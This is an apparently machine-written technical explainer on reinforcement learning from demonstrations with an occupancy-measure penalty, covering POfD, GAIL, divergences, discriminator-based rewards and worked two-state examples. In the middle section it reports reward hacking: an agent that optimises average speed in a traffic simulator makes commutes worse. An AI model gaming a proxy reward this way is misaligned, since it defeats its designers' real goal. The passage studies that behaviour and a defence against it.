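# Learning from demonstrations with an occupancy-measure penalty when the expert's policy is unknown

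## What the method does and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by trial and error. The agent tries actions and receives rewards from the environment, and training makes the actions that lead to higher reward more likely. Recordings of an expert doing the same task, called *demonstrations*, can speed up training or shape the result. One way to use them is to keep the environment's reward (the *task reward*) and subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the expert's. The designer has only a few demonstrations and doesn't know the *expert policy*, the rule that produced them, so there is no way to look up what the expert would do in a situation outside the recordings. The penalty therefore has to compare samples of situations and actions from the demonstrations with samples that the agent produces when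 it runs.

A wheeled robot might have to cross a cluttered room to its charging dock, receiving a reward of 1 when it docks and 0 at every other moment. The only demonstration is a log of one drive in which a person steered it there, rather clumsily, by remote control. *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations* (Kang, Jie and Feng, 2018) studied this kind of problem, where rewards are rare and demonstrations are few and imperfect. In seven of their eight simulated control tasks, Kang and colleagues supplied a single recording of an agent whose training they had deliberately stopped early.

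### Reinforcement-learning terms

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment. For the robot, it includes its position, its heading and the obstacles around it. An *action* a is something the robot can do in that state, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A *rollout* is the sequence of states and actions from one run of a policy, from start to finish. A *demonstration* is such a sequence produced by the expert policy π_E.

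The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, docking at step 100 is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and docking at step 200 only about 0.13, so docking sooner gives a higher return. J(π) is the average return over all the rollouts a policy π might produce, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes J(π).

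*Policy gradient* methods do this by small steps. They run the current policy, see what return followed each action, and shift the policy's parameters θ so that the better actions become more probable. In symbols the direction of the step is

∇J(π_θ) = E[ ∇log π_θ(a|s) · Q(s,a) ],

where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and the expectation adds up discounted terms along a rollout. The formula also shows why the docking robot is in trouble. Suppose it must pick the right one of four directions twenty times in a row. A policy that moves at random succeeds about once in 4²⁰ rollouts, roughly a trillion. Until it does, every observed return is zero, every estimate of Q is zero, and the step has no direction at all.

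### Three uses of a recording

*Behavioural cloning* fits a policy to the recorded pairs (s_i, a_i) by choosing θ to maximise Σ log π_θ(a_i|s_i). This is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require running the agent. When the agent does run, its errors can compound. If the robot drifts a little to the left of the recorded path, it enters a state that is not in the data, so its next action is a guess, which may take it further off the path. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute cloning's need for large amounts of data to this compounding of errors. In their experiments, cloning performed satisfactorily on several simulated walking tasks once it had enough data, but on the hardest, a humanoid, it never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's score. On a simple arm-reaching task, however, it needed less expert data than their own method.

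That method belongs to a second family, pure imitation by matching visited states and actions. The agent acts in the environment during training, which compares its *occupancy measure* ρ(s,a), the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, with the expert's. Ho and Ermon train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell the expert's pairs from the agent's, and reward the agent for pairs that are classified as the expert's. A robot that drifts off the path now gets less reward at every step until it returns, so training can correct the drift. On the humanoid, their agent matched the expert at every dataset size they tried.

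The method has two drawbacks. The agent needed about as much experience in the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts. And even if the docking robot matched its driver perfectly, it would reproduce the driver's detours. Li, Song and Ermon (2017) note in *InfoGAIL* that if the expert acts suboptimally, so will any policy trained on rewards recovered from the expert.

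Adding the task reward back removes that ceiling, and this is the method whose details the rest of the subject concerns:

maximise J(π) − λ · D(ρ_π, ρ_E).

J(π) is the return from the task reward, ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the agent and the expert, D is a *divergence* (a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise), and λ is the *penalty weight*. At λ = 0 the recording has no effect. As λ grows, the task reward matters less and the method approaches pure imitation. In between, the agent gains by leaving the expert's path wherever the extra return exceeds λ times the extra divergence. Suppose the driver docked at step 200 and a shortcut docks at step 100. The shortcut adds about 0.23 to the return, so with λ = 0.5 the agent does better by taking it if it raises the divergence by less than 0.46.

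*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) writes the trade-off differently. Its reward is λ times an imitation reward plus (1 − λ) times the task reward, so λ = 0 gives plain reinforcement learning and λ = 1 gives pure imitation. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best, so λ = 0.5 in that paper corresponds to a penalty weight of 1 in the formula above.

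*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) surveys many other uses of demonstrations. For instance, a designer can start training episodes from recorded states, or mix the recording into the stored experience from which the agent learns. Mixing in the recording normally requires a reward for each recorded step. Kang and colleagues list as an advantage that the penalty requires no such rewards, so the driver's log can consist of states and actions alone.

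### Total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The formula does not specify the divergence D. Three divergences are common in this literature, and their differences can be illustrated with a single fork in the robot's route, at a sofa, where the driver would go left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent. In the definitions, P and Q are two distributions over the outcomes x, and M = ½(P + Q) is their even mixture.

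- *Total variation*: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, and it never exceeds 1.
- *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when the outcomes come from P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.
- *Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence*: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M). It is symmetric and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

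Now compare the driver with two agents, one that tosses a coin at the sofa and one that always goes left.

| | Coin-tossing agent | Always-left agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| KL(expert‖agent) | 0.37 | infinite |
| KL(agent‖expert) | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| JS | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The always-left agent is the closer imitator by three of the four measures. The exception is KL(expert‖agent), which is infinite because the driver sometimes does something this agent never does. KL(agent‖expert) penalizes the agent only for what the agent itself does, and the driver often goes left. The choice of divergence therefore determines which departures from the expert are penalized most heavily.

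Ho and Ermon define the JS divergence without the two factors of ½, which doubles every value, so the coin-tosser's is 0.20 instead of 0.10. A penalty weight copied from one definition to the other is wrong by a factor of two.

In the real problem, the outcomes are all the state-action pairs the robot could visit, rather than two turns at a sofa. Nobody can tabulate ρ_E over all those pairs, and the single drive covers very few.

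### What the penalty is for

Kang and colleagues used the penalty to help with exploration. The docking robot gets no information from the task reward before its first success, but comparing its behavior with the driver's log gives it a score at every step from the beginning. Their intuition is that the agent should mimic the demonstration early on, while it has no other signal, and explore on its own once it has acquired some skill. Zhu and colleagues had the same aim with a robot arm that worked from camera images. In their block-stacking task, the task reward changed only when the arm moved between the stages of reaching, lifting and stacking. With both rewards together, the agent solved all six of their simulated manipulation tasks, which it could not do with either reward alone, and the final agents earned higher returns than the human demonstrations. The agents also had the help of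 starting some episodes from recorded states.

Robotics research still addresses this concern. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines a sparse task reward, which stays dominant, with a dense reward derived from imitation, but the dense reward is based on progress towards a predicted motion rather than on a divergence.

Another purpose is to transfer the expert's *manner* of acting. In *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the task reward for an animated character can be as simple as forward progress over an obstacle course, while a set of motion clips shows how running, jumping and rolling should look. A discriminator trained on the clips supplies a "style" reward. It takes pairs of successive states rather than state-action pairs, so the method is closely related to the state-action penalty but is not an instance of it. *Adversarial Motion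 Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) uses the same weighted sum of a user-specified task reward and a style reward learned from clips, as does later work on humanoid robots. *DAMP* (2026) adds the two terms with separate weights, and *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives a weight of 0.9 to the task and 0.1 to resemblance to 127 clips of human walking.

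*HuMBLE* (2026) argues that adversarial training is sensitive to reward scaling and discriminator design, and that a style reward gives the user only indirect control over the resulting movement.

The penalty can also restrain an agent when the task reward is incomplete. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else, and in practice will write down a stand-in, or proxy. In the paper's traffic simulator, a few automated cars move among human drivers, and the proxy for short commutes is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. An agent that optimises average speed alone breaks this correlation and makes commutes worse than under the ordinary driving policy, which is an example of *reward hacking*. Penalising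 distance from ordinary behaviour keeps the agent where average speed still tracks commute time. The reference policy here is built on a standard model of human driving and can generate as much data as needed, but a designer with one recorded drive would have far less data to define the behaviour the agent should stay close to.

These purposes require different penalty weights over the course of training. If the penalty is there only to help a robot find its dock, it becomes a hindrance once the robot has learned to dock, and the designer would want its weight to fade. If it is there to teach a walking style, it has to stay in force so that the style lasts to the end of training. If it is there to restrain the agent, it matters most late in training, when the agent has become good at exploiting whatever the task reward leaves out.

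### Origins

Ho and Ermon's 2016 method started from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, but it learned the policy directly and used no task reward. A year later Li and colleagues added a task reward, which they called "reward augmentation". Their agent learned to drive in a racing simulator from human demonstrations, with an added penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road, and the penalty significantly increased the distance it covered. Imitation was the main objective, and the task reward served as a correction to it. Zhu and colleagues also combined imitation with a task reward, on a robot arm, in early 2018.

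Kang and colleagues published their method, Policy Optimization from Demonstration (POfD), later the same year. They credit both predecessors with the mixed reward but say these treated it as a heuristic with an intuitive explanation. They claim to have derived the mixture from an explicit objective, return minus a weighted JS divergence between occupancy measures, and to have proved a guarantee of improvement if the expert's actions are better than the agent's by some margin early in training. Laidlaw and colleagues later studied occupancy penalties specifically as a remedy for reward hacking, and believe they were the first to do so. They cite POfD as a way to explore efficiently with human data.

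## Why occupancy measures are compared instead of policies

The most direct way to penalize an agent for behaving unlike the expert is to compare its policy π(a|s) with the expert's policy π_E(a|s). Kang and colleagues start with such a penalty, a Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policies, but reject it as infeasible because π_E is unknown. They instead use a divergence between occupancy measures, and justify the switch with a theorem showing that each occupancy measure corresponds to a single policy. The theorem is correct, with a proviso about states that the policy never visits, but it doesn't make the two penalties equal.

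### What a comparison of policies would need

Computing a divergence between policies requires the expert's action probabilities, but a recording contains only the actions the expert took. At the sofa, the driver's log shows one left turn, which is consistent with a driver who always goes left there, one who goes left 90 per cent of the time, and one who goes left half the time. A longer log doesn't help much, because a robot with continuous positions and headings almost never returns to exactly the same state. The designer could fit a model of the driver by behavioural cloning and compare the agent with that model, but the penalty would then depend on the model's extrapolations in states the log doesn't cover.

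Even a designer who knew π_E would have to choose how to combine the divergences between the two policies, one for each state, into a single number. Kang and colleagues, in their proof of policy improvement, take the largest value over all states. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) uses an average over the states that the expert visits. Laidlaw and colleagues write the penalty commonly used for language models as an average over the states that the agent visits. These choices can give very different values. Suppose the agent and expert do opposite things in one state, where each spends a thousandth of its time, and behave identically everywhere else. The largest total variation is then 1, while both averages are 0.001.

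### The occupancy measure

An occupancy measure combines where a policy goes with what it does there, so the weighting of states is built in. For a policy π,

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and the probability is over runs of π. Every visit to the pair counts, later visits less than earlier ones. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ makes the whole measure sum to 1. Summing over actions gives the *state occupancy* ρ_π(s), and ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s) π(a|s).

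A world with two states is enough for a worked case. Every run starts in state A, where the actions are to stay or to leave. Leaving leads to state B, which has one action and no way out. The expert always stays, so its occupancy measure puts a weight of 1 on the pair (A, stay). The agent leaves with probability 0.1 at each step, so it is still in A at step t with probability 0.9ᵗ. With γ = 0.9,

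ρ_π(A) = 0.1 × Σ_t (0.9 × 0.9)ᵗ = 0.1/0.19 = 0.526.

Nine tenths of that, 0.474, belongs to (A, stay) and one tenth, 0.053, to (A, leave). The remaining 0.474 belongs to B.

The return is a weighted sum of these numbers:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a).

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) treats this identity as well known. It comes from summing the discounted rewards by state-action pair instead of by time step. It makes J linear in ρ, although J isn't linear in π. Suppose each step in A gives a reward of 1 and B gives none. Always staying in A returns 10 and leaving at once returns 1, but a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay returns 1.8, well below the halfway value of 5.5.

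The designer can also sample ρ_E without knowing π_E, by letting the expert act and stopping the run after each step with probability 1 − γ. The run then ends at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so its last state-action pair is an exact draw from ρ_E. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) organises an agent's experience in such episodes. If recordings already exist, the designer can instead weight the pair at step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) estimates the expert's discounted rewards from recordings in much the same way.

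However, a recording ends, and at γ = 0.99 the pairs in a 200-step log carry only 87 per cent of the total weight. The designer has to assign the other 13 per cent to what happens afterwards, for instance to a "docked" state in which the robot remains. The 200 pairs are also not independent draws, since each state follows from the one before. Syed and colleagues assume a set of independent trajectories, but the docking robot has only one.

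In a large environment, most estimated values of ρ_E are exactly zero when there are only a few recordings. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would then keep the agent away from any state-action pair just because it wasn't recorded. They therefore apply a smooth penalty to the difference between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures.

### Which measures a policy can produce

Many distributions over state-action pairs are not the occupancy measure of any policy. In the two-state world no policy can put more than 0.9 of its weight on B, because every run begins in A. Write p₀(s) for the probability of starting in s, and T(s|s′,a′) for the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. A valid measure has no negative values and satisfies, for every state s, the *flow constraint*

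Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′).

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, compares this to the conservation of traffic on a road network. The weight at a state equals the weight from the start plus the discounted weight that arrives from other pairs. The agent's numbers satisfy this for state A, where 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.526.

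The constraints are linear, so the valid measures form a convex polytope (*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and any mixture of two valid measures is also valid. Total variation, KL and JS divergence are all convex in ρ_π, and J is linear, so every local maximum of J − λD over this set is also a global maximum. This guarantee does not carry over to optimizing the parameters of a neural-network policy, because they do not map linearly to ρ.

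The frequencies in a recording can violate the constraints. For example, if the floor is slippery and the robot happened not to slip during the recorded drive, no policy can reproduce those frequencies exactly.

### From an occupancy measure back to a policy

Syed and colleagues prove the correspondence on which Kang and colleagues rely. It concerns *stationary* policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Any ρ that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy

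π_ρ(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s,a′),

and any stationary policy whose occupancy measure is ρ must obey the same formula.

The proof begins with an equation that the occupancy measure x of any policy π satisfies:

x(s,a) = π(a|s) × [ (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) ].

A visit at step 0 contributes to the p₀ term, and any later visit contributes to the sum because it comes one step after some pair (s′,a′).

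For a given π, this equation has only one solution. Let d be the difference between two solutions. The term with p₀ cancels, which leaves

d(s,a) = γ π(a|s) Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

Take absolute values and add up over all pairs (s,a). Since the probabilities in π and T sum to 1, the result is Σ|d| ≤ γ Σ|d|. With γ below 1, that is possible only if d is zero everywhere. (Syed and colleagues get the same result by showing that the matrix of the system is invertible.)

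If ρ satisfies the flow constraints, multiplying both sides of the constraint for s by π_ρ(a|s) turns the left side into ρ(s,a), so ρ solves the equation for π_ρ. That equation's only solution is the occupancy measure of π_ρ, so ρ is that measure. In the other direction, ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s) π(a|s), and dividing by ρ_π(s) gives back π(a|s).

The division fails where ρ_π(s) is zero. Ho and Ermon, and later Kang and colleagues, call π_ρ "the only policy" with occupancy measure ρ, but this is true only when ρ gives every state some weight. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a more careful version, taken from a textbook by Puterman, in which the policy is arbitrary in unreachable states. If the driver never takes the robot behind the sofa, ρ_E is zero there, and it is the same whether the driver would turn round or hit the wall once behind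 it. A robot that strayed there could not work out what the driver would do, even if it knew ρ_E perfectly. The penalty encourages it to return only because spending time in the driver's states lowers the divergence.

The restriction to stationary policies also matters, because an agent can match the occupancy measure of a mixed set of demonstrations exactly and still produce runs that resemble none of them. Suppose one demonstrator always stays in A, another always leaves at once, and each supplies half of the recordings. The average of their occupancy measures puts 0.5 on (A, stay), 0.05 on (A, leave) and 0.45 on B. By the formula, the matching stationary policy leaves with probability 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, at every step. It will sometimes leave at step five, which neither demonstrator ever does. Its return is still the average of theirs, whatever the rewards, and Syed and colleagues use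 this fact to replace a random mixture of policies with a single stationary one.

### Why the two divergences differ

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity*, cite the theorem and conclude that

D_JS(π_θ, π_E) = D_JS(ρ_πθ, ρ_πE).

If the agent's policy agrees with the expert's in every state the expert visits, both produce the same runs and therefore the same occupancy measure. Conversely, if the occupancy measures agree, the policies agree in every state that either one visits. So, as long as the comparison of policies leaves out unvisited states, the divergence between policies is zero exactly when the divergence between occupancy measures is zero. The theorem doesn't constrain their sizes when they are not zero, and in the two-state world they differ greatly.

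| | Total variation | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, in state A | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| Occupancy measures | 0.526 | 0.230 |

The total variation is 0.526 because the expert has a weight of 1 on (A, stay) and the agent has 0.474. Only 0.053 of that comes from leaving. The other 0.474 comes from time in B, where the two policies cannot differ because there is only one action. Weighting the states differently does not make the policy and occupancy divergences equal for JS divergence either. The largest policy divergence is 0.036, which is also the average over the expert's states because the expert visits only A. The average over the agent's states is 0.019.

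The occupancy divergence includes the later consequences of a deviation, and how much they add depends on γ. In this example, the occupancy total variation is 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ). At γ = 0, only the first action counts, so the value is 0.1, the same as for the policies. Laidlaw and colleagues note this equivalence for one-step problems in general. At γ = 0.5 the value is 0.18, and at γ = 0.99 it is 0.92. The divergence also depends on the environment. If B sent the agent straight back to A, the value at γ = 0.9 would fall from 0.526 to 0.174, with both policies unchanged.

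There are limits to the discrepancy. Let ε be the average total variation between the policies over the expert's states. Then

ε/2 ≤ TV(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves the upper bound. The lower bound follows from the triangle inequality. With the agent's policy held fixed, replacing the expert's state occupancy with the agent's changes the state-action distribution by at most TV(ρ_π, ρ_E). The result is ρ_π, which differs from ρ_E by TV(ρ_π, ρ_E), so ε is at most twice that distance. Driving the occupancy divergence towards zero therefore brings the policies together on average. This makes Chen and Xu's substitution defensible as a surrogate, although the two quantities are not identical.

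Kang and colleagues prove their guarantee of improvement in terms of the *largest* policy divergence, which neither bound controls. In the earlier example, the agent and expert spend a thousandth of their time in a state where they do opposite things. If that choice has no later effects, the occupancy JS divergence is 0.0007, although the largest policy JS divergence is log 2, or 0.69. An algorithm that minimises the occupancy divergence could leave this disagreement almost unchanged. The guarantee therefore motivates their algorithm but doesn't directly cover it.

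Whether a penalty should account for later consequences depends on the task. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in favour of doing so, from a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. One policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. The two policies' individual actions were close, but the small difference accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions is therefore small, even though the occupancy measures differ vastly. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a lower bound on improvement in the true reward across all environments.

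The same property is a drawback when the deviation is good. If a robot turns into a shorter corridor and then drives as carefully as its driver would have there, it still spends the rest of the trip in states the driver did not visit. Each of those steps adds to the divergence, so a good turn with lasting effects can be penalized as much as a bad one.

### Normalisation and the penalty weight

Syed and colleagues, Ho and Ermon, Kang and colleagues, and Chen and Xu leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their measures sum to 1/(1 − γ) and each value is an expected discounted number of visits. Laidlaw and colleagues keep the factor. Multiplying both arguments of total variation, KL divergence or JS divergence by a constant multiplies the result by the same constant. Leaving out the factor therefore multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. In the two-state world,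 the JS divergence becomes 2.30, above its usual maximum of log 2. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they "slightly abuse" the divergence in this way.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the docking robot's shortcut was worth taking if it raised the normalised divergence by less than 0.46. With unnormalised measures and the same λ, this threshold drops to 0.0046, so the designer would have to reduce λ to 0.005 to keep the original trade-off.

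Laidlaw and colleagues normalise both the return and the occupancy measure by multiplying them by 1 − γ, while Kang and colleagues normalise neither. If the divergence scales in proportion to the occupancy measures, both conventions give the same trade-off for the same λ. But if J(π) − λ · D(ρ_π, ρ_E) combines an ordinary return with a normalised measure, λ has to be 1/(1 − γ) times as large to have the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise the square root of a divergence, so when normalisation scales the divergence by 1 − γ, it scales the penalty by the square root of 1 − γ. A published λ is therefore of little use without γ, the definition of the divergence and the normalisation of both terms.

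Tran and colleagues describe a similar hazard in transport research. For a trip of finite length, multiplying the undiscounted expected number of visits to a road link by the number of travellers gives the expected traffic on that link. The normalised discounted measure gives a probability instead. Visit counts also measure decisions rather than time. If one of the robot's actions lasts a second and another a minute, the designer must weight the counts by duration to get the time spent.

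### Comparing states alone

Some recordings contain no actions. For example, a video of a person walking shows positions but not muscle forces. The designer can still compare the state occupancies ρ_π(s) and ρ_E(s), as in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022).

Comparing only states often loses little information, because most actions are reflected in the states that follow. In the two-state world, the total variation falls from 0.526 to 0.474 and the JS divergence from 0.230 to 0.202, because the state-only versions omit the action of leaving. But if two actions lead to the same next state, a state-only penalty cannot distinguish them. A robot that follows the driver's path to the dock at the driver's speed would incur no penalty for wasting power by running its motors against each other. The correspondence theorem also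 fails when only states are compared, since many policies can share the same state occupancy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their guarantee against reward hacking also holds for state-only occupancy if the reward doesn't depend on the action. They also compared the state-only and state-action versions in four simulated environments, with five training runs for each setting, and reported the median true reward at the best penalty weight. The chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy more heavily than KL does. With chi-squared, the state-action version did clearly better in the traffic simulator (−1,150 against −2,180) and in glucose monitoring (−47,600 against −54,700), but worse in a simulation of pandemic policy (−11.17 against −10.68). In a small grid world, the difference was within the noise. With KL divergence, each version did better in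 two environments. Including the actions is therefore a sensible default when the recording has them, but it doesn't always help.

Pairs of successive states, which Peng and colleagues used with their motion clips, are a compromise. They identify the action whenever different actions in a state lead to different next states, and they can be obtained from video or motion-capture recordings alone.

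## Turning the penalty into a reward

A policy-gradient method needs a reward for each step the agent takes, but the penalty λ · D(ρ_π, ρ_E) is a single number for the whole policy, and its exact value is unknown. Kang and colleagues deal with both problems by training a discriminator. Its score estimates the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence from samples, and its output on each state-action pair supplies the extra reward for that pair.

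### The divergence as a classification problem

The discriminator D(s,a) takes a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training maximises the score

V(D) = E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))],

where E_E averages over the expert's occupancy measure and E_π over the agent's. A discriminator that is always certain and always right would score 0. One that always outputs ½ scores −log 4, about −1.39. Both averages can come from samples, the first from the demonstrations and the second from the agent's rollouts.

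*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced this kind of training for models that generate data, derives the best discriminator for two fixed distributions. D can take a different value at every pair, so one can maximise each pair's contribution separately. For a single pair the contribution is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Its derivative, ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), is zero at

D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)),

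and this is a maximum because the contribution is concave in D. Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = ρ_E/ρ_π, the density ratio. The discriminator therefore recovers the ratio of the two occupancy measures without computing either one. Where they are equal, D* is ½.

Substituting D* into the score gives

V(D*) = KL(ρ_E‖M) + KL(ρ_π‖M) − log 4 = 2 · JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − log 4,

where M is the even mixture of the two measures. Half of V(D*) + log 4 is thus the JS divergence.

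In the two-state world, the expert gives "stay in A" a weight of 1 and the agent gives it 0.474, so D* = 1/1.474 = 0.679. D* is 0 for leaving A and for being in B, because the expert does neither. The score is log 0.679 + 0.474 × log 0.321 = −0.925. Adding 1.386 and halving the result gives 0.230, which is the JS divergence calculated directly earlier.

Any other discriminator scores lower, so with exact averages, (V(D) + log 4)/2 is a lower bound on the divergence. For example, a discriminator that outputs 0.6 for staying and 0.1 for everything else gives 0.193 instead of 0.230. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) likewise states that training generative models minimises the JS divergence only in the idealised case where the discriminator is optimal.

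The formula for D* also assumes that the two sets of samples have equal total weight. Suppose the designer trained an ordinary classifier on 200 expert pairs and 50,000 agent pairs pooled together. Even if the agent matched the expert perfectly, the best output would be about 0.004 everywhere, because so few of the pairs come from the expert. Averaging the loss over each set separately, or drawing batches of equal size from both, avoids this.

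### From the discriminator to a reward

The penalised objective now becomes

J(π) − λ · JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = J(π) − (λ/2) · max_D V(D) − constant.

With D held fixed, the only part of V that depends on the agent's policy is E_π[log(1 − D)]. The return J(π) is also an average over ρ_π, divided by 1 − γ, so the two terms combine into the return from a single reshaped reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) − c · log(1 − D(s,a)), with c = (1 − γ)λ/2.

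The second term is the *demonstration reward*. It is never negative, and it grows with D, the probability the discriminator assigns to a pair being the expert's. In the two-state world, −log(1 − D) is 1.135 for staying in A and 0 for every other pair. The factor 1 − γ comes from normalising the occupancy measures, and the factor ½ comes from the definition of the JS divergence. Kang and colleagues use neither factor, so their c is λ.

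"Policy Optimization with Demonstrations" describes the result as "implicit dynamic reward shaping". It is dynamic because the discriminator changes as the agent changes, and so does the reward for the same action in the same state. Unlike the best-known kind of reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, this penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

### Why the discriminator can stay fixed during a policy step

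The derivation held D fixed, but the optimal discriminator depends on the agent. If the policy parameters θ change, so does ρ_π, and D* with it. The full derivative of the score has a term for each effect:

dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂D) · (dD*/dθ).

The second term is zero because D* maximises V, so ∂V/∂D is zero there. For a small policy step, the agent can therefore treat the demonstration reward as an ordinary fixed reward. Ho and Ermon give the same result for a maximum over cost functions, where the policy gradient equals the gradient with the maximising cost held fixed.

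We can check this in the two-state world. Let x be the agent's weight on "stay in A". Differentiating the JS divergence, including the change in D*, gives a slope of ½ log(x/(1 + x)), which is −0.567 at x = 0.474. With D fixed at 0.679, the slope is ½ log 0.321, which is also −0.567.

The agreement holds only for small steps. If the agent switched to staying every time, the fixed discriminator would predict a divergence of −0.068, but a divergence cannot be negative, and the true value is 0. A large step can also overshoot. At the sofa, the driver goes left 90 per cent of the time and the agent chooses left or right with equal probability, so D* is 0.643 for left and 0.167 for right, giving rewards of 1.03 and 0.18. An agent that fully optimised these rewards would always go left. Only the driver would then ever turn right, so the next optimal discriminator would output 1 for a right turn,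 and the reward for turning right would be infinite.

Ho and Ermon limit how far each step can move the policy, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new policies. They say they do this because the gradient estimates are noisy, but the limit also guards against this kind of overshoot. The argument for fixing D also assumes that D is optimal. In practice, the discriminator gets only a little training between policy steps, so the agent follows the gradient of a lower bound on the divergence rather than of the divergence itself.

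Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an image generator can learn from the derivative of the discriminator's output with respect to the image. In imitation learning, the output instead serves as a reward that a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise, so the designer doesn't need a differentiable model of the environment.

### The training loop

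Kang and colleagues' method, POfD, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and store the states, actions and task rewards.
2. Update the discriminator to raise V on these pairs and the pairs in the demonstrations.
3. Replace each stored reward r with r − c · log(1 − D), using the updated discriminator.
4. Take a policy-gradient step with the new rewards.

Step 4 doesn't depend on where the rewards came from, so it can use any standard policy-gradient algorithm. The sum can also include other rewards. Chen and Xu add a curiosity reward, between 0 and 1, that is larger where the agent is worse at predicting the consequences of its actions. It is meant to help in states where neither the task reward nor the demonstrations provide guidance.

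The loop needs few demonstrations but a lot of the agent's own experience. On most of their simulated walking tasks, Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 state-action pairs per round for 500 rounds, or 25 million in total. Their smallest expert datasets for those tasks had four recordings of about 50 pairs each.

Kostrikov and colleagues cut the experience the agent needs by an average factor of ten by keeping old transitions in a buffer and reusing them. The relabelling in step 3 makes this possible because it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator whenever the algorithm draws an old transition, so the update never uses an outdated demonstration reward. However, the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies the agent has had during training, so its output no longer gives the density ratio for the current policy. Reweighting the old samples would correct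 this in principle, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make the updates noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore left them out, and report that the algorithm worked well without them.

### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Kang and colleagues also give a theorem about how demonstrations can improve a policy. It uses the *advantage* A_π(s,a), which is the expected return after action a in state s minus the average over the actions that π itself would choose there. Their Assumption 1 is that, early in training, the expert's actions are better than the agent's by a margin of at least δ on average:

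E[A_π(s, a_E) − A_π(s, a)] ≥ δ,

where a_E comes from the expert's policy and a from the agent's. The theorem then bounds the return of a new policy π from below:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − 2γ(4β ε_E + α ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + δ/(1 − γ).

L(π) is an estimate of the new policy's return based on the states that the old policy visits. α is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and β is the largest JS divergence between the new policy and the expert's in any state. ε_E is the largest absolute advantage under the expert's policy, and ε_π is the largest under the agent's.

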